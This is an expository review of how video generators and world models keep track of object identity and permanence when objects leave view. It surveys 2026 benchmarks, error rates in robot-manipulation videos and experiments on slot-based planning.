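The best-known physics benchmark for video generators barely tests object identity. For *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025), Motamed, Culp and colleagues filmed 66 physical events twice, from three angles, and had models continue the videos. The score mainly measures whether movement occurs in the right places at the right times. It could therefore miss a swap between two similar balls, which wouldn't change where movement occurs. A score of 100 percent means that a generated video differs from the real one only as much as two real takes differ from each other. The best model of the time scored 29.5 percent. *Physics-IQ Verified* (2026) improved the benchmark's prompts and scoring but kept the same task.

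Tests in which the camera turns away are more relevant. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, gave 23 video generators tasks such as showing a cat jump onto a bed while the camera turns away and back. The cat should be on the bed when the camera returns. In some videos it was still on the floor, and in others it had vanished or split into duplicates.

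Only 2,073 of the 9,600 videos showed the target leaving and returning clearly enough to judge. Gen3C, which stores a 3D record of the scene, brought the target back most often, in 73 percent of its videos. It scored 0.71 out of 1 for the target's state when the target had moved, but 0.56 when the target had changed without moving, for example by tipping over. A record of where things were doesn't include changes that happen out of view.

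Lu and colleagues also argue that larger models don't help, because the score fell from 0.66 for the version of Wan with 1.3 billion parameters to 0.62 for the version with 14 billion. This is weak evidence of a decline, because the scores cover only the 14 to 18 percent of videos in which the target returned, and these were different videos for each model.

*MemoBench* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten generators using 360 reference clips in which an object leaves the view and returns. None scored above 0.6 for making the object reappear. The score is SAM 3's confidence that it has found the object, averaged over the frames after the return, so even a perfectly drawn object may score below 1. LTX-Video's score of 0.33 is too high because the model barely moved the camera, so the object often never left the view. The score also uses only the most confident mask in each frame, so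 bringing back two cats instead of one would not lower a generator's score.

Human labels give a clearer error rate. In *RoboProbe*, Yang, Ni and colleagues (2026) had two annotators check 761 generated videos of robots handling objects. The table shows the percentage of videos with each error.

| Generator | Objects vanish, appear or duplicate | Objects pass through or into solid surfaces |
|---|---|---|
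| Cosmos3 Nano | 12.6 | 10.5 |
| ABot-PhysWorld | 13.8 | 14.6 |
| Cosmos 2.5 | 15.9 | 11.4 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 30.4 | 21.6 |
| Wan2.2 5B | 56.2 | 53.1 |

The first three were built for robotics and similar physical tasks, and they made fewer errors than the two general generators. But even a 12.6 percent error rate is a problem for a robot that compares several videos of possible futures. If errors are independent, there is a 74 percent chance that at least one of ten videos contains such an error. A robot that picks the most promising video may pick one in which an obstacle has vanished.

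*Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has the closest match to the two balls. In one task, three coloured balls roll into a tunnel in parallel lanes. When Gemini Omni Flash continued the video, it added a fourth ball and put the balls in the wrong lanes. In another task, three identical cups, one with a ball under it, sit on a turntable that makes half a turn. Seedance 2.5 drew the rotation correctly but then showed the wrong cup being lifted, the one now standing where the cup with the ball had started.

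These are single examples, and the benchmark ranks 14 models by human preference without reporting how often each was correct. Zhang and colleagues also trained Cosmos3 Nano on 1.5 million videos of such tasks. Among the four models that directly continue a video, the trained version ranked first, and its rating implies it would beat the runner-up in about 78 percent of comparisons. But the test used the same 150 kinds of scene as the training and did not include the untrained version, so the ranking doesn't show whether the training carries over to new situations or how much it helped.

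Lin (2026), in *Persistent Computational State*, argues that a simulated world may be lost because of the software running the model, even when the model could have kept it. This software often discards the model's internal state between requests, on the assumption that it can be recomputed later, but Lin argues that some of it can't be. This is plausible for long interactive sessions, but it can't explain the V-JEPA 2 results, where the predictor had the relevant frames in the same input. *WorldRuler* (2026) stores each object's state explicitly outside the network and uses it to correct the picture during denoising.

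### Whether explicit objects help with planning

A planner uses a world model to imagine the results of many action sequences and chooses the one that ends closest to a goal. With K slots, it can measure the remaining distance as

J = (1/K) Σₖ ‖ẑₖ − z_k,goal‖²

where ẑₖ is the predicted content of slot k. This works only if each slot keeps the same object. Suppose slot 1 should end at position 0 and slot 2 at position 10. If the objects arrive correctly but the slots have swapped, each slot is off by 10, and J is 100 instead of 0. The planner would reject a perfect plan.

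A planner can avoid mismatching predicted and goal slots by trying every pairing and using the one with the smallest total difference. But if two objects look identical, this method counts either arrangement as a success, which is right for two interchangeable boxes but wrong for two cups when one hides a ball.

*Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the quality of the slots affects planning. In the main task, an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. The study compared slots from SlotContrast, which separated the agent and the block cleanly, with slots from VideoSAUR, which split objects and mixed them with the background. Some versions also received the agent's position, and some had to predict one hidden slot from the others during training. The table gives the percentage of successful plans.

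| Slots | No additions | Agent's position | Hidden slot | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast | 84.7 | 85.3 | 72.0 | 82.7 |
| VideoSAUR | 74.7 | 73.3 | 52.0 | 85.3 |

Poor slots lowered performance by ten points, but the two additions together made up for the loss. Across successive training stages of SlotContrast, planning success rose with slot quality (correlation 0.96) and then levelled off. Later stages may also have improved the slots in ways that the quality measures don't capture, so the correlation doesn't isolate the effect of separating objects.

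The team also compared its slot model with two models that have no object structure. DINO-WM predicts the patch embeddings of a pretrained network, and LeWM predicts one embedding for the whole scene. When objects in the first task changed colour, the slot model kept the highest success rate, DINO-WM's fell moderately and LeWM's collapsed. No model did well when the objects changed shape. On a second task, in which a robot arm moves a cube, the slot model and DINO-WM were about equally robust.

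Nazirjonov and colleagues conclude that much of the robustness comes from the pretrained features rather than the slots. The slot model's remaining advantage may also come from its features, because it used DINOv3 while DINO-WM used the older DINOv2.

Both tasks involve only a few objects, which all look different from one another. *Slot-MPC* (2026) reports that planning with slots was more efficient than planning with whole-scene representations and solved long tasks that were hard for other methods. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026), a review, finds the evidence strongest for tasks made up of separate objects, such as manipulation, and weaker for clutter, fluids and objects that change shape. Computation is another limit, because the work of modelling interactions grows with the square of the number of objects, according to the survey *World Models*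 (2026).

### From image errors to world models

Errors on still images don't reliably predict how well a world model will do. They can understate its ability, because video offers cues that a single picture lacks. A model that merges two balls in one frame may separate them in the next if they roll at different speeds. SlotContrast and VideoSAUR both learn from changes between frames, although VideoSAUR's poor slots show that motion alone doesn't guarantee clean separation.

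With repeated views, the model also has to recognise objects it has already counted. *CountVideoBench* (2026) tests this with a moving camera. In 83 percent of its videos, at least one object leaves the view, and no single frame is certain to show them all. A model that counts each frame separately may report too few objects, while one that adds to its count each time an object comes into view may count the same object twice.

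Tests on still images can also make a model look better than it is. V-JEPA 2's encoder detected the ball perfectly, but the model lost the ball in its prediction. A model could pass every binding and counting test on single pictures and still fail as soon as an object goes out of sight.

Whether an early error compounds depends on how the model uses later evidence. When Xie and Alanwar showed the ball again in the last four frames, V-JEPA 2's prediction changed only for the moment just before the ball reappeared, and even then the prediction included the ball in only 15 percent of scenes. The model did not use the ball's return to infer where it had been while out of view.

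How much these failures matter depends on the task. Pushing a single block doesn't require well-separated slots, since VideoSAUR's muddled ones were enough for 85 percent success once the model had the agent's position and the extra training. Finding the cup with the ball under it requires keeping track of which cup is which, and checking stock in a warehouse requires an exact count. These errors can also distort tests of a robot's control program inside a generated video, because a vanishing cup can make a failed grasp look successful or a successful one look failed. Yang and colleagues warn of such misjudgements but did not measure how often they occur. The planning experiments measured the effect of poorly separated slots, but not the effect of objects vanishing or trading places.
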